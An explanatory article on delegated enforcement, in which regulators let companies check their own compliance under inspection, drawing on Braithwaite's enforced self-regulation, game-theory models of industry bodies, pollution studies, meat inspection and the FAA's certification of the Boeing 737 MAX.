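# When regulators can leave enforcement to the companies they regulate, under inspection

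## How a regulator hands enforcement to the regulated company

In delegated enforcement, a regulator leaves a company to check its own products or conduct, inspects how the company does so, and keeps the power to take the task back. It lies between direct regulation, where officials do the checking, and simple trust. Regulators of weighing machines, airlines, coal mines and drug laboratories have used some version of it. The usual argument for it is that no government can afford enough inspectors to do the work itself.

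Before a British garage can sell fuel through a pump, someone has to test the pump and pass it as fit for trade. That can be a local government inspector. Since 1999, according to the government's guidance page *Approved verification*, it can also be the firm that made, installed or repaired the pump, provided the firm has official approval and runs a certified quality system. The firm's own staff then do the testing and stamping. Officials audit them regularly, and approval lasts for a limited time and can be lost, according to *Weights and measures*, an advice page for businesses in Northern Ireland. In August 2026 the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Approved Verifier Register* (2026) listed Fairbanks Environmental Ltd as an approved installer and repairer of fuel-measuring instruments until May 2028. The entry also named an outside certification body, UK Metrology Board Ltd.

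Under the *Weights and Measures Act 1985*, a minister delegates enforcement by approving a company to make checks that an official would otherwise make. The minister may first audit the company's systems and procedures, under the section headed *Approval of persons to verify equipment manufactured etc by them*. The standard is the legal limit of error for the pump. The company's internal control unit, the staff who check whether its work meets the rules, tests and stamps the pump, and the Act obliges the company to keep the unit's quality system in force. Inspection is the regulator's examination of the work, or of the company's checking of the work.

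The company also reports to the regulator. Douglas Michael, a law professor who studied American federal programmes of this type, thought them feasible only if companies report on their own compliance while the agency monitors them closely and keeps some ordinary surveillance and direct enforcement. Finally, the regulator can undo the grant. An inspector who finds the official stamp on an untested pump can suspend the approval. Under the *Weights and Measures Act 1985*, the minister then upholds or lifts the suspension, and can also withdraw an approval by written notice. In a removal, the regulator orders or presses the company to take a named manager out of a post.

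### What each party knows and wants

The argument for delegating enforcement starts with how little officials see. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite compared government and company inspections of an American firm's drug plant in Australia. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew he was coming. The parent company's compliance group normally sent three people, unannounced, twice a year for more than a week. Company inspectors also know the product and can use methods that officials can't. One quality manager suspected that his laboratory staff would record 100 per cent strength whatever their tests showed, so he slipped understrength samples into their work to see who would notice.

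To find and stop violations, a regulator depends heavily on what people choose to tell it. An American drug executive told Braithwaite that staff were instructed to answer only the questions that inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, asked, whereas the company's own compliance staff could ask anyone any question.

A company knows the most about its own conduct and has the most reason to keep quiet about it. Braithwaite concluded that drug firms kept one kind of record to allocate blame internally and another to obscure it from outsiders. But people within a company have different interests. A marketing manager with an impatient customer wants a borderline batch approved, while the president, who would have to answer for an injury, can usually accept losing one batch.

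Members of an internal control unit know the company well, but the company also pays them. In the drug industry they seem to have won promotion and standing by finding problems, as a regulator would want. When asked whether the auditors from headquarters were part of his team, a production manager in Guatemala called them "a pain in the ass", which is perhaps also a good sign. An external auditor, an outside body that assesses the company's controls and reports on them, generally sees procedures and records and knows less about the daily work. It has a reputation to protect, but it would also like to keep the company as a client.

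Much of this evidence is anecdotal. Braithwaite drew on research that covered more than 200 senior executives in fifty transnational companies. The executives often spoke under a promise of confidentiality, so other researchers cannot trace the quotations. The impressive compliance groups also belonged to the more reputable drug firms, which a regulator would worry about least.

### Arrangements that look similar

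A company may be better at finding its own faults without being more willing to act on them. Braithwaite regarded this as the basic weakness of voluntary self-regulation, where businesses police themselves and no regulator backs the rules. He would still use it where little harm could result. His example was a toymakers' association overseeing the durability of toys rather than their safety.

Sometimes the state gives enforcement to an industry body that polices its members. The US National Association of Securities Dealers inspected its members' offices and books for breaches of the rules of the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Braithwaite reports that the association inspected 45 per cent of its members in 1968, and that the SEC inspected 5.5 per cent of non-member dealers in 1969. These inspection rates cover different years and different dealers, and they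 don't include what the inspectors found. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) calls the arrangement "audited self-regulation", under which the agency keeps powers of review and independent action.

In that case, an association of competitors does the checking. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, a survey of the economic literature, says that such bodies have expertise and can write and enforce rules more cheaply than the state. But they can also use the rules to keep newcomers out and prices up. Capture is a regulator's or auditor's drift towards serving those it oversees, and Ogus cites the view that it is present in self-regulation from the start.

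Management-based regulation requires a company to plan for a risk and manage it, without prescribing a method or a measured result. It leaves open who checks compliance. American chemical plants, in Cary Coglianese's example, must assess the risk of accidents, develop procedures to reduce it and make sure that people follow them. One of the two federal standards covers more than 25,000 sites. Officials could in principle inspect every plan themselves, so a planning duty does not by itself delegate enforcement. In practice the two go together because, as Coglianese and Lazer point out in *Management-Based Regulation*, regulators have to intervene at several stages of production and nobody can say exactly what good management is. A planning duty can also exist without a statute. In *Management-Based Strategies*, Coglianese and Nash (2006) compare the accident-planning provision of the Clean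 Air Act with Responsible Care, a programme of the chemical industry's trade association, which also requires plant managers to assess accident risks and write an emergency plan.

Under private certification, a private professional's signature replaces the agency's approval. Braithwaite found a similar arrangement in the US rules on oil spills. Companies that produced, distributed or stored oil had to write a spill-prevention plan, and a Professional Engineer had to certify that it followed good engineering practice. No official approved the plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency read it only if oil spilled. The agency could then seek penalties of up to $5,000 a day if the company had departed from the plan.

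Ogus sorts all such schemes by how free the rule-makers are from government and how much legal force their rules carry. Enforced self-regulation, Braithwaite's term for his own proposal, ranks low on independence and high on legal force. The company writes the rules and checks that they are followed, but a public agency has to approve them, and breaking them is an offence.

### Braithwaite's proposal of 1982

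Braithwaite objected to uniform rules. Most countries required company accounts to be "true and fair" or to follow accepted standards, and he argued that this was so vague that a defendant could always find an eminent accountant to approve its books. A code detailed enough to convict anyone would suit neither a bank nor a backyard business. He proposed that the government compel each company to write rules for its own circumstances. Citizens' groups and other interested parties could comment on the draft. The agency would then approve it or send it back as too weak, and could not approve rules below a minimum set by the legislature. For coal mines, he suggested that the law might direct the agency to use its approvals to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year.

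The company would next set up and pay for an independent compliance group to inspect its operations and recommend discipline. Government inspectors would spend most of their time inspecting that group. They would test whether it was independent and tough, and check how many violators the company had punished and how severely. They would still spot-check the plants occasionally, and would keep directly inspecting firms too small to support a compliance group.

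The scheme depends on the compliance director's duty to tell the agency when management overrules the company's inspectors, either by continuing a violation or by refusing to discipline an offender. Failing to report this is a crime. The inspectors' routine findings otherwise stay confidential, because people write less frankly when they expect a regulator to read their reports. Braithwaite also suggested that compliance directors could sign a quarterly declaration that, for each violation found, either the company had corrected it or they had reported it.

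Prosecution would then be fairly rare. The state could prosecute any breach of an approved rule, but would leave most offenders to company discipline and save its prosecutors for firms that ignored or subverted their compliance groups. The director's report would give the prosecutor evidence and identify insiders worth subpoenaing. If government inspectors discovered a hidden, uncorrected violation for themselves, confidentiality would be no defence.

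Braithwaite expected the duty to report to have most of its effect before any case reached court. He cited Kepone, a chemical that earned Allied Chemical about $600,000 a year in profit. After it polluted the James River, it cost the company almost $30 million in fines, fees, settlements and restitution. Allied's chief executive had not known what Kepone was until the scandal broke. Braithwaite thought that if a compliance group had told top management and threatened to go to the regulator, the company would almost certainly have fixed the problem. The figures make that plausible, but the example assumes that the group would find the discharge and be willing to make the threat. The harder question is whether companies would tolerate such a group.

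### Forerunners and admitted weaknesses

Both halves of the scheme already existed in 1982, though Braithwaite could find no regulator that had fully combined them. One half is public enforcement of rules that a company wrote. Before flying a new route, an airline proposed its own flight path, approach altitudes and survival equipment. The national aviation authority approved these rules and punished violations, with penalties that included prison in Australia. The method depends on how well the regulator reviews the rules before approving them. When an Air New Zealand aircraft crashed in Antarctica with 257 people aboard, breaches of such rules on minimum altitude became a major issue at the inquiry. Braithwaite put part of the blame on regulators for not scrutinizing an unusual route more closely.

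American coal mine operators wrote their own plans for ventilation, dust and roof support, and the federal mine safety agency approved them. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to sixty days in prison for not following the approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking rules that a company had written and the government had approved.

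The other half is company enforcement under public supervision, which the mines also had to some extent. Designated miners examined the workings before each shift and recorded hazards in a book. Federal inspectors read the book and cited a violation only if it had not been corrected. The examiners regularly recorded serious violations. But Braithwaite found no prosecution of an examiner for leaving one out, so the mines offer little evidence about the criminal penalty his scheme relies on.

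Drug-testing laboratories came closest to this arrangement. In 1978, after allegations that companies had replaced animals that fell ill during drug tests, the FDA required every testing laboratory to have a Quality Assurance Unit. The unit reported to management, which could no longer plead ignorance. Industry objected that if the FDA could read these reports, and consumer groups could obtain them, the units would write them as public relations, so the FDA agreed not to ask routinely for the findings. Braithwaite proposed to avoid the same problem by requiring compliance staff to report to the regulator only when management overruled them.

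He acknowledged the weaknesses. Approving thousands of separate rulebooks might cost more than their simplicity saved. He guessed that it would not, since officials by then spent a couple of working days on most mine plans, although an innovative one could take thirty. Local bargaining might produce cosy deals, so he wanted some limits, such as the maximum level of coal dust, to be national and closed to negotiation. He had "no satisfactory answer" to the objection that company lawyers would write loopholes into the rules, except that they already exploit the complexity of ordinary law. Readers of his drafts worried most about the independence of the compliance group, and he agreed that nobody could guarantee it, because a management that cannot sack its inspectors can still cut their travel and give them bad offices.

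### What the 1992 book changed

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, kept the scheme and made it part of a larger theory of enforcement, to which Ayres brought game theory. Their regulator begins with persuasion and moves to harsher measures only when a company fails to respond: a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence and finally its permanent loss. They drew this as a pyramid, wide at the bottom because most cases should end there. The middle levels matter because a regulator whose only sanction is closing the business can hardly ever use it, and companies know that. The regulator can also put pressure on individuals. In a hypothetical case in the book, a regulator hints to a cooperative company that it might dismiss an uncooperative plant manager, without ordering it to do so.

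A second pyramid ranks whole systems of regulation, with enforced self-regulation above ordinary self-regulation and below direct command by the state. An industry that abuses its freedom moves up the pyramid. The 1982 article treated delegation to large companies as a settled design, but the book makes it conditional on how they behave. The book also relaxes the duty of companies to write their own rules. An agency could publish default rules for everyone and let a company propose its own instead, which would help small firms. Where the people at risk have little influence, Ayres and Braithwaite would set defaults that favour those people, so that a company must argue for any change.

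When the same inspectors deal regularly with the same firms, they build cooperation, but their familiarity also makes capture and bribery more likely. Rotating the inspectors protects against corruption but damages the cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite's larger addition was a public-interest group that would watch the relationship so that it could continue, such as a trade union in workplace safety or an environmental group in pollution control. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. Such groups can also be captured, so rival groups, and rivals within each group, must be able to compete for the role.

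Ayres and Braithwaite called their case for this third party purely theoretical, and the evidence for the pyramids was not much stronger. An earlier survey of 96 Australian agencies, which Braithwaite had worked on, found a cluster of regulators that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. This fits the theory, but Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that the data could not show how well those agencies met their goals.

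Legislators adopted the book's ideas about sanctions more readily than its ideas about public-interest groups. In *The regulatory state and beyond*, Colin Scott finds a well-built pyramid of sanctions in Ireland's Consumer Protection Act 2007 and the same principles in a British statute of 2008. He thinks readers long neglected the book's ideas about actors outside the state. He also reports an objection from lawyers that a regulator that responds to a company's attitude will treat identical breaches differently, which violates the principle that law applies equally to everyone. Scott proposes that regulators publish their enforcement policies and what they do under them.

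## When to hand over the checking, and how much

Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramids are based on how a company behaves, but the nature of the work matters too. Coglianese and Lazer start from what a regulator can observe. A company plans its work, carries it out and produces results, and a rule can apply at any of those stages. A rule about methods might tell a meat plant which equipment to install. A rule about results would limit the bacteria in the meat and leave the choice of equipment to the plant. A management rule would require the plant to work out where contamination could occur and write a plan to prevent it.

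Prescribing methods works when companies resemble one another and their technology changes slowly, because officials can study the problem once and apply the answer everywhere. If officials can measure results cheaply, they can regulate those instead and let each company look for its own cheapest way to comply. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management rules where companies differ widely and results are hard to measure.

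Food processing suits this approach. When the FDA wrote a safety rule just for fruit juice, it said that no two processors used the same ingredients, techniques or buildings. Testing the finished food is a poor substitute for knowing the plant, because perishable food may have to ship before the results arrive and contamination varies even within one lot. Chemical accidents are even harder to measure, because they are so rare that a clean record is little evidence that a plant is safe.

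When results are hard to measure, delegation is also hard to police. A regulator that can't measure contamination well enough to set a limit can't use contamination figures to tell whether a company's plan is working. It has to judge the plan, the company's records and whatever an inspector happens to see. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a company's expertise is most useful for finding hidden hazards, which are also the easiest to keep hidden. A company gains little by recording a hazard that inspectors would probably miss and that would cost a lot to fix. Variety among companies is a milder problem, since an inspector can take time to learn how an unusual plant works.

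The FDA's early experience with fish processors was discouraging. Its inspectors visited each processor once a year and examined one product line. On about half of the visits that line wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork. Three years after the planning rule took effect, most processors still had plans that broke it, though this doesn't show how much fish was contaminated.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

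Coglianese and Lazer model the company's decision in two steps. Planning costs *C*. Carrying out the plan brings a net gain *M*, which can be negative and which the company learns only after planning. The expected penalty is *P₁* for not planning and *P₂* for planning but not following through. A company that has a plan will carry it out if *M* is greater than −*P₂*, meaning that any net loss is smaller than the expected penalty. It will plan if the expected payoff from having a plan, minus *C*, is greater than −*P₁*. Because these are expected penalties, a large fine has little effect if companies don't expect the regulator to find the violation.

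What a regulator has to enforce therefore depends on what the company would do anyway.

| Would planning pay without a penalty? | Would carrying out the plan pay? | What the regulator must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with enough access to see how the company planned |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. A 1989 Massachusetts law relies on the second. It requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to look for ways to use less, but not to adopt any of them. In one survey, about 80 per cent of the plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, though "at least some" is a low bar and the figure is self-reported.

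In the third case, enforcement can backfire by discouraging companies from investigating. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a company that sees a 10 per cent chance that a study will uncover a saving of $1 million. The study's expected value is $100,000, so the company will do it if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the study uncovers a measure that would benefit only the public, and the regulator would force the company to adopt it at a cost of $2 million, the expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the company won't do the study. A regulator that requires companies to act on findings therefore also needs to require them to investigate. Similarly, if each fault an internal control unit discovers brings an expensive order, management has a reason to keep the unit small.

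### How many findings a company must act on

Suppose a factory has 100 faults. Government inspectors find 10 and have them corrected. The company's own staff would find 60, but management would correct only a share of them, *h*. If the regulator hands over the checking and stops its own, the company corrects 60*h* faults, which is more than 10 only if *h* exceeds one sixth. A management that ignored four out of five of its staff's findings would still correct 12 faults, so delegation can look attractive even to someone who distrusts companies.

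This calculation, however, treats all faults as equally harmful. Suppose 90 of the faults are minor and do one unit of harm each, while 10 are grave and do 20 units each. The inspectors find a tenth of each kind, nine minor faults and one grave one, and so prevent 29 units of harm. The company's staff find 54 minor faults and six grave ones. If grave faults are also the most expensive to repair, management will bury those first. It must then correct 29 minor faults to match the inspectors, so *h* has to exceed 29/60, or nearly one half. If a grave fault does 100 units of harm, the inspectors prevent 109 units. To do better, the company has to correct all 54 minor faults and at least one grave one, or 55 of its 60 findings.

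A regulator can also hand over the work and keep some or all of its own checks. If it keeps half of its inspections, and so finds 5 per cent of the faults the company leaves, the total corrected is 5 + 57*h*. This is more than before delegation once *h* passes about 9 per cent. If it keeps all its inspections, the total is 10 + 54*h*, which is never less than the original 10, but the regulator saves nothing because it gives up no inspections. How many it can safely give up depends on *h*, which it can't observe directly. Penalties for concealment may raise *h*, and spot checks help the regulator estimate it.

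The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that company staff are equally good at finding minor and serious faults. Still, the number of corrected faults can rise after delegation even as the factory becomes more dangerous, so a regulator should ask which faults the company found but did not correct.

### A threat of government enforcement

An industry body has a similar temptation, because it works for the members it polices. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models what happens when the government could step in. In the model, a customer gives money to an agent, such as a broker, to invest. Only the agent knows how the investment did, so the agent can report a bad result after a good one and pocket the difference.

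Customers can discourage cheating by letting agents keep a larger share of good results, or someone can investigate reports of bad results and punish agents who lied. Punishment is limited because agents start with no wealth to lose. With more investigations, customers don't need to pay agents as much to keep them honest. An industry body that maximizes its members' welfare therefore investigates very little, since its members collect the higher pay. The government, which in the model cares about customers, would investigate more, but each investigation costs it more than it would cost the industry body.

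DeMarzo and his colleagues find that the industry body investigates just enough to keep the government from adding investigations of its own. This happens because the industry body first chooses how many reports to investigate, and the government sees that choice before deciding how many to add. Suppose the government wants 30 out of every 100 bad results investigated and the industry body would prefer five. If the body investigates five, the government adds 25. Members face 30 investigations either way, but the government's cost more, customers pay for them, and some customers take their money elsewhere. The industry body therefore does better by carrying out all 30 itself.

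This result is appealing for a regulator with a small budget, since the threat works without being carried out. But it depends on the government seeing how much the industry body really investigates. In *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (van Koten, 2018), the government finds out only afterwards, so the industry body can announce 30 investigations and then do fewer. If the government believed the announcement, it would stay away, and the body would quietly go back to five. A government that expects this does the investigating itself, and the more it does, the less reason the industry body has to investigate. In equilibrium, the industry body investigates nothing and the government pays for everything. The result is the same whether the two sides move simultaneously or the government commits first.

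Under Van Koten's fairly light remedy, the government checks that the industry body carries out the investigations it announced, and penalizes the body if it doesn't. The government needn't dictate the body's policy or repeat its work.

Laboratory experiments support both versions. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2016) found that players behaved as the 2005 model predicted, and van Koten later found the same for his own model. Because the experimenters set the payoffs, these results are evidence that the reasoning is consistent, but they can't show that a real government's threat is believable. The model also leaves out capture, because it assumes that the government always acts for customers. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), by the same economists as the 2005 model, shows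 that an industry body's investigations can displace the penalties that a bad reputation would otherwise impose, leaving customers worse off.

### The stock exchanges

American stock exchanges have worked under such a threat since the 1930s. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 made them register with the new SEC and discipline their own members, and the SEC could suspend or withdraw an exchange's registration. William O. Douglas, who became the SEC's chairman in 1937, said the government would keep a loaded shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. In 1938 Richard Whitney, a former president of the New York Stock Exchange, was found to have been stealing from his customers. The exchange then accepted a reorganization that its old guard had resisted, including a full-time paid president. The 2005 model would predict roughly this response once members took the threat seriously, although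 the scandal alone might have been enough to bring it about.

Congress extended the arrangement in 1938 to dealers who traded outside the exchanges, which led to the National Association of Securities Dealers. The association's later history looks more like van Koten's version. In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police its dealers properly, and the association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. The SEC could see the association's rules, staff and disciplinary process much more easily than it could see how hard the association was using them against its most important members.

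The incentives changed again when exchanges became companies with shareholders. In 2004 the SEC warned that such an exchange might spend too little on regulation. In 2007 the dealers' association and the New York exchange's enforcement arm merged into the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers under the SEC. A Cato Institute paper argues that the SEC controls exchanges too firmly, and that they have substantial advantages over government in setting corporate governance and disclosure standards. Nobody can rerun the period without the SEC, so this history can illustrate the models but can't show which is right.

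### Two tests on pollution

The evidence on outcomes is better for pollution, because American factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the Environmental Protection Agency every year since 1987. Researchers can follow individual plants before and after a programme begins and compare them with plants outside it.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used these reports to test Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that the chemical industry's trade association created in 1989, after the disaster at Bhopal in India and a decade of falling public approval. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove,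 but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

The sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size in the same industry.

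Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. The industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, but improvement sped up only among non-members.

King and Lenox were cautious about the finding that members did worse, which was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies. That check has little statistical power, because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their releases more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. It is safer to conclude only that the study found no sign that the programme helped. King and Lenox contrast the programme with the nuclear power industry's own inspection body, which had a government regulator behind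 it and twice passed its assessments of troubled plants to that regulator.

The industry replied that the programme had changed, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A new management system had replaced the codes, and members now had to take part in a security programme with outside verification. So the 2000 results apply to a version without sanctions or outside checks. They are evidence against trusting an industry to police itself, but weaker evidence about delegation under inspection.

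State planning laws like the one in Massachusetts come closer to delegation, because a public authority imposes the duty. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those in 14 states that had adopted such laws with those elsewhere. Where the laws applied, releases fell by about 30 per cent relative to other plants, and companies were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. The effect appeared only in about the first six years. Perhaps companies ran out of cheap improvements, or perhaps they came to treat the plan as paperwork.

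Both studies rely on figures that the plants reported themselves, so a law that draws officials' attention to those figures might change the reporting as well as the pollution. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* shows formally that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. The comparison between the two programmes is also imperfect, because Bennear counted pounds of chemicals while King and Lenox weighted them by toxicity. Still, a legal duty to plan seems to have achieved something for a while, and a promise to a trade association does not.

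### Who sorts the carcasses

American slaughterhouses show what happens when a regulator hands over a task its own staff used to do. Federal law requires US Department of Agriculture inspectors to be present in the plants and examine carcasses. For most of the twentieth century they did so by sight, touch and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that catches tumours and bruises but misses bacteria. In 1996 the department added a rule requiring each plant to identify the points where contamination could enter, set a limit for each point, monitor it and keep records.

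In the late 1990s, the department started a pilot project in which employees of volunteer plants took over the first sorting of carcasses, removing those with visible disease or defects. At first, inspectors mainly watched the employees. The inspectors' union sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the law required inspectors to inspect carcasses themselves rather than watch others do it. The department put an inspector back at a fixed position on each line, and in 2002 the court accepted the revised project.

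The arrangement became a permanent option for chicken and turkey plants in 2014 and for pig plants in 2019. In a chicken plant that chooses it, employees sort and trim the birds before they reach a single government inspector, who looks at every carcass. The older systems used up to four inspectors on a line. A second inspector moves around the plant and checks samples of the birds employees have passed, as well as records and hygiene. The government still examines live animals, condemns carcasses, tests for *Salmonella* and can stop the line. The plant decides how to train its sorters. The department offers guidance but doesn't require a course.

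In principle this frees inspectors to look for dangers they can't see on a passing carcass, but it is less clear whether they are equipped to do so. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report in which the General Accounting Office, the auditor for Congress, found that plant inspectors could check whether a company followed its contamination plan but generally lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Two of the largest district offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Inspectors also recorded repeat violations inconsistently, partly because the department had never settled what counted as one.

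The safety data from the pilot are thin. The department concluded that its 20 pilot chicken plants performed at least as well as ordinary ones. In 2013 the same congressional auditor, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, objected that this evaluation had used data from only two periods of two years and that the department had not properly evaluated the pig and turkey plants. Only five pig plants were in the pilot, and all had volunteered. The department's inspector general found that three of those five were among the ten pig plants with the most recorded violations between 2008 and 2011. The higher counts could mean that these plants were dirtier, or that their inspectors had more time to write up violations because they no longer spent all day on the line.

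Limits on *Salmonella* would help answer the question because they would let the department judge plants by their results, but the department has struggled to impose them. In 2001 a federal appeals court struck down its *Salmonella* standard for ground beef, partly because it measured bacteria that were already on the meat when it reached the plant. In 2024 the department proposed keeping raw poultry with high levels of certain strains off the market, but it withdrew the proposal in April 2025.

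Much of the recent argument has been about line speed. The 2019 rule removed the limit of 1,106 pigs an hour for plants that used the new system. In 2021 a federal court in Minnesota restored the limit because the department had refused to consider injuries to workers. In March 2025 the department extended waivers that let some pig and poultry plants run faster, and announced that it would write new rules on line speeds. Companies have kept the job of sorting despite several disputes, and there is no good evidence that this has made meat either safer or more dangerous.

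### How much American law allows

The slaughter case depended on the wording of one statute, but the US Constitution sets a more general limit. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give government power to a private body unless a public agency keeps control of it. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers set binding wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which the industry proposed prices and a federal commission approved them.

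The doctrine is mainly a problem for private bodies that punish others. A company that tests its own fuel pumps exercises no power over anyone else, and even in aircraft certification, where company engineers make findings for the government, the agency can overrule them. But many American programmes rely on private bodies that govern an industry. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* cites the organization that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid, and others in banking, clinical laboratories and Medicare.

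FINRA reached the limit when it tried to expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the SEC could review the decision. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that expelling Alpine before SEC review probably violated the doctrine. It barred FINRA from doing so until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time for seeking review had run out. The ruling was preliminary and did not restrict FINRA's other powers. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

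In 2020 Congress set up a private Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety, under the Federal Trade Commission. A federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled against the authority in 2022 because the commission couldn't change its rules. Congress then gave the commission that power. In 2024 the same court accepted the rule-making but rejected the enforcement, because the authority could investigate, search and penalize people with no supervision from the commission until a late appeal. Two other appeals courts had upheld the law.

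On 30 June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three judgments and told the courts to reconsider them. Three days earlier, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it had upheld a telephone subsidy fund run by a private company, because the company remained subordinate to the federal agency and the agency made the decisions. Schemes are more likely to pass that test if officials can step in before a private decision takes effect. The ruling doesn't settle whether a review at the end of the process is enough, which the appeals courts had disagreed about.

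## The checking staff inside the company

The power to overrule a company's decisions is of little use to an agency that doesn't understand them. Boeing's own employees, acting for the US government, did most of the work of certifying the 737 MAX 8 airliner as safe. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

### How a company engineer comes to act for the government

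The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that the design of a new type of aircraft meets its safety standards before airlines can fly it. Congress has let the government delegate parts of this work since the 1920s. In 2005 the FAA combined several older schemes into Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a company's internal control unit makes official findings. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 report by an expert panel that Congress had ordered, describes how ODA works.

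A company that applies for FAA authorization must show that it has the staff, facilities and experience to do the work, and must follow an FAA-approved procedures manual. Boeing holds authorizations for new designs, changes to designs, production, and major repairs and alterations. An authorized company sets up a unit whose members can approve a design, witness a test or inspect a part on the FAA's behalf. While making a finding, a member is legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it, although the company pays the member's salary. The company must give members enough authority and must not let their other duties or other people interfere with their work for the FAA.

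Delegation is optional, so the FAA can keep any finding for its own engineers. According to the Department of Transportation inspector general's 2015 audit, *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*, industry representatives wanted the agency directly involved in critical projects with new features, and the FAA wanted to focus on areas where a company lacked experience. That left a great deal to the companies, and one manufacturer approved about 90 per cent of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

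The company, rather than the FAA, now reviews every unit member's work, and it sends the agency the results of its own audits. An FAA team completes an 18-item checklist each year and audits the unit every two years.

### What the FAA missed on the 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing learned that American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Boeing responded by putting new engines on the existing 737. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, an industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots in simulators.

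The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s by pushing the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air, a choice that a Boeing engineer questioned in December 2015. Boeing had designed MCAS for extreme manoeuvres but extended it to lower speeds in normal flight. Aviación al Día (2021) reported from the official investigations that this made the system significantly riskier and that Boeing employees signed off on the final design.

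The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes from earlier models. Citing a second inspector general's audit, Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that Boeing didn't list MCAS, so the agency didn't focus on it. The safety assessment Boeing submitted left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. FAA test pilots knew by the summer of 2016 that MCAS would operate at lower speeds. Boeing mentioned the change to other FAA staff too, but played down its importance.

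FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash. In January 2019 they began to question Boeing in detail, and they drafted a report concluding that an independent reader of Boeing's assessment could not have worked out how the software operated. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed, and they never finished it.

Investigators disagreed about how far delegation was to blame. The House Transportation Committee thought the FAA had delegated too much. An international review panel, quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*, concluded that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the agency is sufficiently involved. But the panel also found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The panel's view fits the sequence of events better. If the FAA had kept more findings but still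 let Boeing decide which changes were significant, its engineers could have spent the extra time on other systems.

The long-term safety record is also evidence against blaming delegation in general. In the 20 years before 2018, American commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 per cent, according to the *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff. But ODA covered only the last part of that period, and many other things also made flying safer.

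In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. This is more worrying than a breach would have been, because stricter enforcement of the same process would not have caught the problem.

### Forty-seven officials and 1,500 unit staff

By the time of the 2021 audit, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, of whom 25 were engineers or technical project managers. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, or 60 for each of those 25. The officials also had their own certification work to do. Delegation is meant to save officials' time, so a ratio like this doesn't by itself prove that oversight was poor, but it makes the choice of what to examine very important.

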